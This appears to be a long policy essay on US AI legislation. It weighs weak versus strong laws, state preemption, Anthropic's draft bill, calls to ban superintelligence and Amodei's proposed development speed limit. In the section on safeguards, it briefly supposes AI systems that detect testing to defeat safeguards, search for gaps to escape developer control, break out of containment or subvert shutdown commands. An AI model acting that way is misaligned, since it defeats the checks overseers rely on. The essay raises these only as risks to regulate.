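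Their argument about money is less convincing. They say that if a measure has a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the most important invention in history, its cost is justified "a thousand times over". But a tiny improvement, even in something that important, may be worth less than the measure costs, and the same money might do more good elsewhere. Their better argument, which doesn't rely on such numbers, is that secure reporting channels and staff for testing would be useful in many different futures and cost very little compared with what AI companies spend.

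They also respond to the fear that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They would rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies, and they leave broad emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. They think officials in the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company. In a shorter article in July, Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers. He also accepts that people who are confident strict regulation is worth its costs will think his approach doesn't go far enough, though he expects them to prefer it to the present situation.

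The strategy is weakest when someone has to use the option. An agency that discovers a dangerous project may know exactly what is wrong and still have no power to stop it. Officials would then have to ask the company to cooperate, improvise with old powers as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, or wait for Congress to pass a law, which good information would improve. Winter and Bullock do mention conditional rules like those Skladany proposed. Leicht likes the idea in theory but thinks legislators will have little interest in it, because voters give them no credit for a law that may do nothing for years.

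### Economic models of a gradual approach

Economists have also used models of learning to ask how fast society should adopt a risky technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy where each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one, so in most cases it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

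In their main illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half the industries using it at that point could not switch back, and the yearly damage in each industry would be one to five times its output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new one grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

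In the model, it can be rational to adopt a more capable technology more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses little by comparison. When the possible damage is small, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

These results support delaying the use of AI rather than delaying a law. Companies in the model bear only part of the damage they might cause, so without regulation they adopt AI too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman would slow them down with taxes, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until people know more. A government would have to introduce either policy early.

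The long delays also depend on assuming that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that some early use might be worthwhile as an experiment if it taught people about the risks. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) studies the case in which people learn about harms by using AI. Learning this way generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can stop using AI later.

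Gans also cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of implants fell 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. If the prospect of stricter law can discourage invention, a legislature that debates AI bills for years without passing one may not spare companies much of the burden of regulation. A clear but imperfect law could sometimes be easier for them to plan around.

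*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up its technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as it learns more. A company that sees a warning sign can go slower than the cap and keep the option to stop.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result in their model, even when the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But they assume that the technology is either good or bad, that nobody can scale it back down, and that the regulator can enforce the cap. They leave open what the cap should be, who should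 set it and how to monitor it. A government would need something like Winter and Bullock's well-staffed agency to run such a system.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued development has taught people a great deal. They published that version of their paper in June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Even without the breach, three years without significant harm should lower the estimated chance that a disaster is coming only from 20% to about 18%, using Acemoglu and Lensman's figures.

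### When the evidence comes too late

Waiting for better knowledge helps only if the legislature can still act once it has that knowledge. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily but can't foresee its worst effects. By the time those effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

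This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this supports laws that legislatures can amend and, equally, model releases that companies can reverse.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave them unprepared. Collingridge worried mainly about dependence that builds up over decades, as it did with cars, but with AI a legislature could miss its chance to act between one session and the next.

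*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that late intervention can cost orders of magnitude more than early intervention. It compares AI failures to epidemics, in which each case can cause several others. Closing a border may stop a disease when there are few cases but achieve almost nothing once it has spread, even though officials know far more about the disease by then. The reason to act can therefore weaken as the evidence grows.

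Suppose a fault in a popular AI agent has affected 100 computer systems, each of which costs $1,000 to repair, and the number doubles every week. Fixing everything today costs $100,000. Ten weeks later, 102,400 systems are affected and repairs cost over $100 million. A $1 million precaution looks wasteful in the first week, when it costs ten times as much as the repairs, but it is less than 1% of the bill ten weeks later.

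Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to accept less complete evidence when harm could spread quickly. If early results from a safety test reveal a dangerous ability, for example, regulators might tighten the rules before the final report is ready. They think the downsides of acting early usually add up steadily, while the harm from delay can multiply.

That is plausible for a fault that can spread through power grids or financial markets. It is less plausible for a biased hiring tool, which may harm many people but doesn't spread to other employers' software. Early rules can also have costs that compound, because an industry that grows more slowly this year has less to build on next year. Kolt and colleagues rely mostly on comparisons with other fields and don't measure these costs for AI. Their argument therefore best supports cheap precautions against fast-spreading harms and does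 little to justify an expensive licensing system.

A legislature that decides to wait can make the delay safer by agreeing in advance on what evidence would end it. Otherwise, opponents can respond to each new warning by demanding stronger evidence. Congress has sometimes guaranteed trade agreements a prompt vote with no filibuster. It could adopt a similar rule for an AI bill, to take effect if, for example, two independent testers found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The bill might still fail, but its opponents would have to vote against it openly after seeing the evidence.

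## Whether a weak law helps or hinders a stronger one

Even a useful law can do harm if it stops a legislature from passing a better one. In the formula for net gain, the term D measures that harm:

D = (p₀ − p₁) × V

Here p₀ is the probability of a better law if the legislature waits, p₁ is its probability if the legislature passes the weak law first, and V is how much more the better law is worth than the weak one. D is negative when passing the weak law makes the better one more likely (p₁ > p₀).

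Suppose a weak law is worth 1 after subtracting its costs and the flexibility it takes away, and a better law would be worth 20 more. If passing the weak law lowers the chance of the better one from 30% to 25%, the expected loss is 1, which cancels the entire gain. If it raises the chance to 35%, the gain doubles. People who think strong laws are far more valuable than weak ones should therefore care about small changes in these probabilities.

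D can't be larger than p₀ × V, so a weak law does little damage to a stronger one that had almost no chance of passing anyway. Until January 2029, a strong federal AI law that Trump opposes has roughly that little chance. But a weak law passed in 2027 could still be in force then, and the Congress of 2029 might see less need for a stronger one.

### How one law affects the next

A weak law can create an office whose staff know the companies, so a later law only has to give that office more power. The reports it requires may reveal dangers that persuade legislators to go further. Companies also get used to complying, so a developer that already employs people to write safety reports will find it less of a burden when a later law requires someone to check those reports. If a law requires audits, it creates an industry of auditors who have their own reasons to want more audits.

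But a weak law may also hinder a stronger one by causing complacency, as Marcus feared when he wrote about SB 1047. Passing a bill uses up committee time and political favours, and a legislator who has spent two years on an AI law may not want to start again. Companies that have adapted to a low standard may defend it, because they can point to it whenever someone proposes a higher one.

The political effort put into a weak bill matters less when there is no stronger bill to support instead. A campaign group gives up very little by issuing a statement in favour of a modest bill, but if it spends a year's funding on the bill, it can't use that money for other campaigns.

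The same provision can also either help or hinder a stricter law. A duty to report incidents might reveal a near miss and build support for a stricter law, but three years without a serious report might make one look unnecessary.

### What experiments have found

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published an experiment in which they asked householders in California to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. About 17% of people who received only this request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had received a request two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and the experiment is the best-known evidence that small commitments lead to large ones.

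Later experiments mostly found a much smaller effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the published results in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and concluded that the effect was real but weak. Nearly half the studies found no effect or a reverse effect. A year later, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, by James Dillard and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.17 even under the best conditions. An effect of that size is like raising the share of people who agree from 42% to 59%.

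Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes the mixed results to several psychological processes that a first request sets off at once. Someone who agrees to the request may start to see herself as a person who supports such causes, but she may also resent being pushed. Which process is strongest depends on the details of the experiment.

Asking for too much first does not work reliably either. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes an extreme request, expects a refusal and then asks for what they want. Campaigners sometimes defend demands for a total ban on similar grounds. Dillard and colleagues found an effect of 0.15, and only when the second request followed quickly. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a later review, found that the technique had a correlation of 0.126 with what people said they would do and 0.052 with what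 they actually did, and the latter was not statistically significant.

These experiments are weak evidence about legislation. The same householder answered both requests, usually within days and without being lobbied in between. A legislature may have different members by the time it considers a stronger bill, and lobbyists may have tried to influence them.

Studies of climate policy come closer to the question, because they test whether support for a mild measure displaces support for a stronger one, an effect called crowding out. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), tested for this effect with a green energy nudge, which signs households up to renewable electricity by default. They began the research after the economist Richard Thaler, a leading advocate of nudges, complained that critics could cite only a newspaper column as evidence of crowding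 out. Loewenstein had co-written that column, as the three researchers recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*.

In all six experiments by Hagmann and colleagues, introducing the nudge reduced support for a carbon tax. The participants in one experiment were people involved in policymaking. Mother Jones' *Support for climate change policies is a mile wide* (2019) reports that support in the first experiment was 70% without the nudge and 53% with it, but warns that the samples were only moderate in size. Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem without paying much.

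When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, or how the government could use revenue from the tax to cut other taxes, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax. People liked the nudge just as much as before, Carnegie Mellon University reported. This is encouraging for supporters of an AI bill who admit that it is imperfect, since the admission may guard against complacency. But they have to keep admitting it after the bill passes, when the governor who signed it will be tempted to claim that the problem is solved.

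Seth Werfel found a similar effect in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Japan. He asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. This group was then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. The comparison with AI is looser because Werfel studied private action rather than a weak law. The finding may apply better to voluntary company promises, including those in the September accord.

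Both studies surveyed people's opinions minutes after they had thought about the milder measure. They show that crowding out can happen, but not how long it lasts or whether it changes what a legislature does.

Research on what governments have done is more encouraging. In *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues found that most governments that put a price on carbon had first adopted milder measures, such as subsidies for renewable energy. The subsidies created solar and wind companies that stood to gain from stricter rules. In *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), Michael Pahle and colleagues add, with Germany and California as examples, that early policies can also make later ones cheaper and build the institutions to run them.

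However, governments that cared about the climate would probably have adopted more climate policies of every kind, so the subsidies may not have caused the carbon prices. AI transparency laws also lack what Meckling and colleagues consider the most important feature of policies like solar subsidies, which is that they pay companies that will later lobby for more. A duty to publish a safety framework pays almost nobody. A law that requires outside audits comes closer because it creates paid work for auditors, but auditors paid by developers may not lobby for anything the developers dislike.

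### Ozone, chemicals and nuclear tests

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a weak agreement that grew stronger. It required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. This would have slowed the damage without stopping it. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

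The treaty made this easier. Scientific panels reported regularly to the member governments, which could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without each country having to ratify a new treaty. But at about the same time, scientists gathered strong evidence that CFCs had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and chemical companies developed substitutes they could sell instead. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Without those developments, the same procedures might have achieved much less.

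People who fear weak laws prefer to cite the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that they posed an unreasonable risk. The agency also had to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling that risk. After ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency had not met this requirement. The EPA then largely gave up on restricting existing chemicals, and Congress did not fix the law's main provisions until 2016.

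The 1976 law may have delayed a better one by giving the impression that someone was checking chemicals. But even without it, Congress might not have passed anything stronger in those forty years, since the industry was powerful throughout. The states helped bring about the eventual reform. As more of them restricted chemicals themselves, manufacturers became willing to accept a stronger federal law in exchange for limits on new state rules.

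The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is harder to classify. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could continue underground. Radioactive fallout declined sharply, which was a large benefit. But the arms race continued, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Kennedy had won over his generals and the Senate partly by promising an active programme of underground testing.

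Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force. One explanation is that the 1963 treaty removed fallout, which had frightened the public, and so weakened the campaign against the remaining tests. But the negotiators had first tried for a comprehensive ban and failed to agree on how many inspections each side would allow. If they could not have agreed on a full ban in 1963, they gave up much less by accepting a partial one than its critics suppose.

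These three cases cannot show whether D is usually positive, because nobody can rerun them without the weak measure and three famous cases are a poor sample of weak laws. They do suggest some things to look for in a bill. A procedure for tightening the rules probably helped in Montreal, and a heavy burden of proof clearly hurt the EPA. The test ban is a warning about measures that remove only the visible part of a danger. An AI law that prevented embarrassing chatbot failures but did nothing about what companies run internally might have the same effect.

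### Amodei's move to binding tests

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a deliberate attempt to start with a weak law. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so strict rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the most serious risks. He says Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy.

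The company therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which could produce evidence for legislators to use in writing more precise rules later. By June, Amodei thought it was time for those rules. He proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which large models would have to pass tests by a qualified outside body. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He added that stricter measures might be necessary if AI became more like nuclear material than aircraft.

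Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. That accusation is hard to test, because strict rules might both reduce the danger and burden Anthropic's smaller competitors.

The essay shows that a company can support a weak law and still ask for a stronger one, but it is poor evidence that the weak laws caused the change. Amodei's main example of the new evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities. He does not credit any report that a company filed under SB 53. Anthropic would have known about its own model without a transparency law, though the public might have learned less.

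The drafting of federal bills provides better evidence. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. The draft also added provisions that the California law lacks, including federal licences for auditors and power for the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for safety reports. Obernolte and Trahan would probably have found it harder to agree on a text without a state law to copy. In this case, a weak law seems to have made a stronger proposal easier to write, although Congress still hasn't passed one.

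State bills offer more mixed evidence. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the more ambitious proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do have become law and could serve as a blueprint for Congress. Using them this way would save work, but it could also fix people's expectations of what an AI law normally requires.

### How a minimum becomes a maximum

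Preemption is the clearest way for a weak law to block a stronger one. A federal safety law normally sets a minimum that states can add to. If the law also forbids states from doing more, the minimum becomes a maximum. Complacency might make a stronger state law somewhat less likely, but this kind of preemption makes it impossible for as long as the federal law lasts.

If there is a 25% chance each year that some large state passes a stronger frontier law, the chance that at least one does so within three years is about 58%. A three-year override of state laws cuts that chance to zero. Because AI companies sell the same models everywhere, people in other states may also lose the benefit of a stronger law.

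The chance of passing a stronger law varies a good deal by state. Doug Fiefia's transparency bill in Utah passed a House committee without opposition in 2026 but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Preemption does less harm where political pressure would have stopped the stronger law anyway.

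The most extreme proposal, the ten-year ban on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill, came with no federal safety rules. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) treats the Senate's removal of the ban as a clear rejection of preemption, but finds that pressure to centralise authority persists. Republicans tried again in November 2025, when they sought to put preemption into the annual defence bill (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*). That attempt also failed. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

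Dean Ball proposed a milder version in October 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would require large developers to disclose how they assess and reduce serious risks. In return, states could not pass several kinds of AI law during a three-year "learning period". Ball thought Americans were too divided about what AI is to settle the larger questions at once. He expected courts to compensate people for harm in the meantime under ordinary liability law.

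A learning period is an attractive compromise if the states would otherwise pass bad laws and most of the learning would happen without those laws. But legislatures learn partly by watching what others try. The audits in Illinois, for example, will show whether auditors paid by AI companies do a serious job. A learning period that prevented such experiments would leave Congress with less to learn from.

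The Great American AI Act also had a three-year limit. It would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock thought courts would read those words broadly, because courts have not let states avoid federal preemption through clever drafting. In one case, California tried to stop inhumane treatment of pigs by banning the sale of their meat. The Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

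On that reading, the draft would have overridden far more than three states' frontier safety laws. Bullock lists a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's new law on automated decisions. He worried most about laws that states had not yet written. He expected AI's danger to become harder to deny between 2027 and 2029, and states to pass rules that would have had no chance in 2026. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the override, partly because they expected companies to use it to challenge state laws in court.

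Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, which he calls one-to-one preemption. Congress could override state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports if it replaced them with strong federal rules on the same subjects. States would lose little if Congress kept the federal rules up to date, but he is less confident that it would. Federal laws are so much harder to pass than state laws that a good standard from 2026 might stay in place long after it had become inadequate.

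Chemical companies accepted a stronger federal law in 2016 partly because they wanted relief from state regulation, and AI companies want the same relief. If Congress preempts state AI laws in return for a weak federal law, AI companies will have much less reason to support a strong one.

### Anthropic's October draft

Four months after Amodei's essay, Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers of frontier models would have to test them, publish the results and have them independently evaluated. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon,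 a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill that would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. No other federal agency could suspend it. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

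An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the framework the company had published in June. But Anthropic had said in that framework that Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law.

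The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is the most useful comparison. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the July version, which she revised in November.

| | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | An agency, either directly or through a court | The Commerce Secretary, whose order the company can challenge | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
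| Outside evaluators | Government should explore licensing them | Commerce licenses them | They register with Commerce |
| State rules on the same subjects | Override only with a rigorous federal law | No new state duties on developers | Overridden |

Zvi Mowshowitz collected the first reactions to the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable", said that Anthropic had done more than other frontier companies, and liked the provisions on auditors' access to information. But he thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important respects, because it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and made an emergency shutdown harder. He also objected that it did not require auditors to be licensed, which he considered the bare minimum.

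Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode went further and thought the bill would leave people less protected than they already were. On his reading, it would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model while making it very difficult for the federal government to do so. Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer. If Calvin is right, the problem goes beyond D, because the bill would remove existing protection and B could be negative as well.

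Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz reproduces much of his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that preemption should be narrow, and promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that some members of Congress would not support a bill that placed no limits on the states.

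That last point was reasonable in October, when Republicans controlled both chambers, and it still partly holds because Democrats need Republican votes in the Senate. But it explains only why the draft included preemption, not why Anthropic offered less in return than Obernolte, a Republican who had long wanted to override state laws, had already accepted in July.

Cimino said the government needed to be able to block models quickly in an emergency, but that someone had to guard the power against abuse. Anthropic had a particular reason to worry about abuse after the June export controls suspended its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock agreed that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit an administration they did not trust. The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem better. The Secretary could act at once, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days,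 and the company could demand a quick hearing where the government had to justify the order. The time limit restrains a hostile official without requiring the government to prove its whole case while the danger is growing.

Cimino defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by saying that Anthropic had taken them from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. SB 53 uses these figures to define the risks that companies must assess and report. The October draft would also use them to limit when the government could intervene, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures for its emergency orders. Legislators chose them for a modest transparency law in 2025, and within about a year they had become the starting point for a much more serious power. This is a small example of a weak law limiting a stronger one. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic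 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the AI incidents that companies had disclosed by early November had come near those figures.

Cimino also mentioned improvements Anthropic had made to the draft since the summer. A court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, and companies would have to report when a model broke out of containment and reached outside systems. Mowshowitz agreed that the power over internal use was a big improvement, but he still thought the draft was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

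Bullock had lost patience by 30 November, when Amodei published his outline for slowing AI development and said states should be largely free to go further. Bullock praised the essay but said people should judge Anthropic by its actions, and that the October draft was the only federal bill it had supported. He did not believe the company had weakened the draft by accident. He predicted it would keep opposing strong laws, and challenged it to prove him wrong by backing a bill that matched the essay.

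His criticism describes the draft fairly, but his prediction may be too confident. Anthropic had also supported three state laws that did not suit every developer. He suggests the simplest test, which the company can take as soon as someone introduces such a bill in the new Congress.

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, which removes most of the danger from preemption but also most of what the industry hoped to gain. Broadband Breakfast asks whether technology companies would accept a federal minimum that left them with much the same patchwork of state laws as before, and Obernolte may ask the same on behalf of his party. Deciding which state laws count as more protective could also take years of litigation.

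If Republicans insist on a stricter override of state laws, Congress could limit it to the exact subjects the federal law regulates and set it to expire early. Congress could also delay the override until the Commerce Department has licensed auditors and issued its minimum standards. State laws would then stay in force until the federal system was working, and companies that wanted to be rid of them would have a reason to help the department finish that work.

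## When partial measures reduce no risk

All the calculations so far have assumed that a weak AI law reduces the danger at least a little. Some people who want to ban superintelligence reject that assumption. They think risk falls only when protection passes a high threshold. If they are right, a law too weak to reach that threshold averts no extinction risk, however cheap or well drafted it is.

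### How risk responds to added protection

In the simplest case, each protective measure reduces risk by the same amount. If a council has ten equally dangerous road junctions, fixing each one prevents a tenth of the crashes. Protecting unrelated targets from cyberattacks can work the same way.

Independent safeguards bring diminishing returns. If each one stops half of the failures that reach it, one safeguard lets through 50% of failures, two let through 25% and three let through 12.5%. The third removes far less risk than the first, but it still halves the remaining risk.

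Real safeguards are rarely so independent. An AI system that can detect when it is being tested may get past three different tests in the same way. If 30% of failures would defeat every safeguard and the rest behave as before, two safeguards let through 47.5% of failures and three let through about 39%. The third then stops about 9 percentage points more, instead of 12.5. If every failure would defeat every safeguard, adding more safeguards would not reduce the risk.

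A safeguard with one gap may not reduce risk at all against someone or something that searches for gaps. Imagine a warehouse with three doors and a burglar who tries each of them. Locking two doors doesn't reduce the chance of a burglary unless the third is locked too. Two locks would reduce the chance by two thirds if the burglar instead picked one door at random and gave up if it was locked. An AI system trying to escape its developer's control might search for gaps, and so might a company looking for the country with the loosest rules.

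In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a related problem they call bottlenecking. AI safety measures all depend at some point on fallible people and devices, such as the regulator who writes the rules or the switch that cuts the power. If the switch fails one time in a hundred, even perfect monitoring can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

Partial measures can still be worthwhile when safety depends on reaching a threshold, if nobody knows where that threshold is. Suppose safety requires somewhere between 0 and 10 units of protection, with every level in that range equally likely. Each unit then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of having enough, just as it would if every unit reduced risk by the same amount. A small measure is worthless only if the threshold is almost certainly well above what it provides and nobody will add enough protection later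 to reach the threshold.

### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Nobody would survive to learn from the failure, as engineers usually do.

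Even if any single developer could kill everyone, making one developer safe can still lower the total risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing the catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A law that makes one of them perfectly safe lowers it to about 59%. If each instead has a 95% chance, the same law lowers the total by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. For the all-or-nothing view to hold, it must therefore also be near-certain that each attempt would be fatal, or that someone else would soon take the safer developer's place.

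In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti argues that slowing AI development "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that only a worldwide ban can prevent extinction. Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, wrote the article after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September 2026. His reason, given in an earlier article for Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, is that no technical solution is in sight that would keep people in control of systems much smarter than they are. If he is right, testing a model before release can show that it is dangerous, but not how to make the next one safe.

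Neither Miotti nor Yudkowsky applies the view strictly. Miotti welcomes a bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September, which would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international agreement. A British ban alone would leave every leading American and Chinese developer free to continue, so he must value it as a step towards something larger. Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and complained in TIME that it asked for too little, but he also called such a pause better than none.

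Sanders and Casar announced the American counterpart to Sobel's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in early September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. According to AI Central's *A Look At The Facts*, the Act would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across broad domains, and systems that can subvert a shutdown command. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety standards and a model review process. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to twenty years in prison, and the government could dissolve their companies.

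Sanders defended the Act by saying that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of just easing off the accelerator. But only the Act's permanent ban follows the all-or-nothing view, since no safety standard would ever make a banned system legal. The pause on other advanced AI would end when the new agency was ready, so it rests on the assumption that regulators can make those systems safe enough. The threshold for the permanent ban therefore matters a great deal. "Match or exceed" is a lower bar than what most people mean by superintelligence, and AI Central notes that several leading companies claim to be near or past it already. Gary Marcus, who shares the sponsors' worry about safety, opposed the permanent ban as too broad and preferred a pause under an independent safety authority. The Act had no cosponsors when Sanders and Casar announced it.

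A ban can also be a partial measure. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, something that costs $1 million today will cost $1,000 in three years. To keep a given level of capability out of reach, regulators would have to watch more and more companies and countries, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised data centres. Hanson thinks this would in effect require a world government. His figure covers the cost of getting answers, which may fall faster than the cost of building a new frontier system, so the problem may arrive more slowly than he suggests. It is still a difficulty for the all-or-nothing view, because a ban that one country ignores, or that starts to fail after fifteen years, also falls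 short of the threshold.

Others deny that there is a threshold. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, rejects his assumption that AI is close to a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence. It argues that AI is more likely to protect humanity than destroy it, for example by helping to develop vaccines against new viruses, and that a ban could block the tools people need. It also favours having independent experts monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. These positions are consistent, because if AI becomes dangerous gradually, regulators have problems to correct at each stage, and ordinary regulation has a reasonable chance of working.

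### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats the risk as something that care can reduce by degrees. He writes that people can never bring it to precisely zero but can make it very small with the right choices. He proposes a law for frontier companies only, with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* sets out in some detail:

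1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
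3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models. They could use it for safety work in the meantime.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed them without matching improvements in safety.

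The fourth element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, the limit imposes a wait to give human researchers time to study a new model before that model helps develop its successor, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

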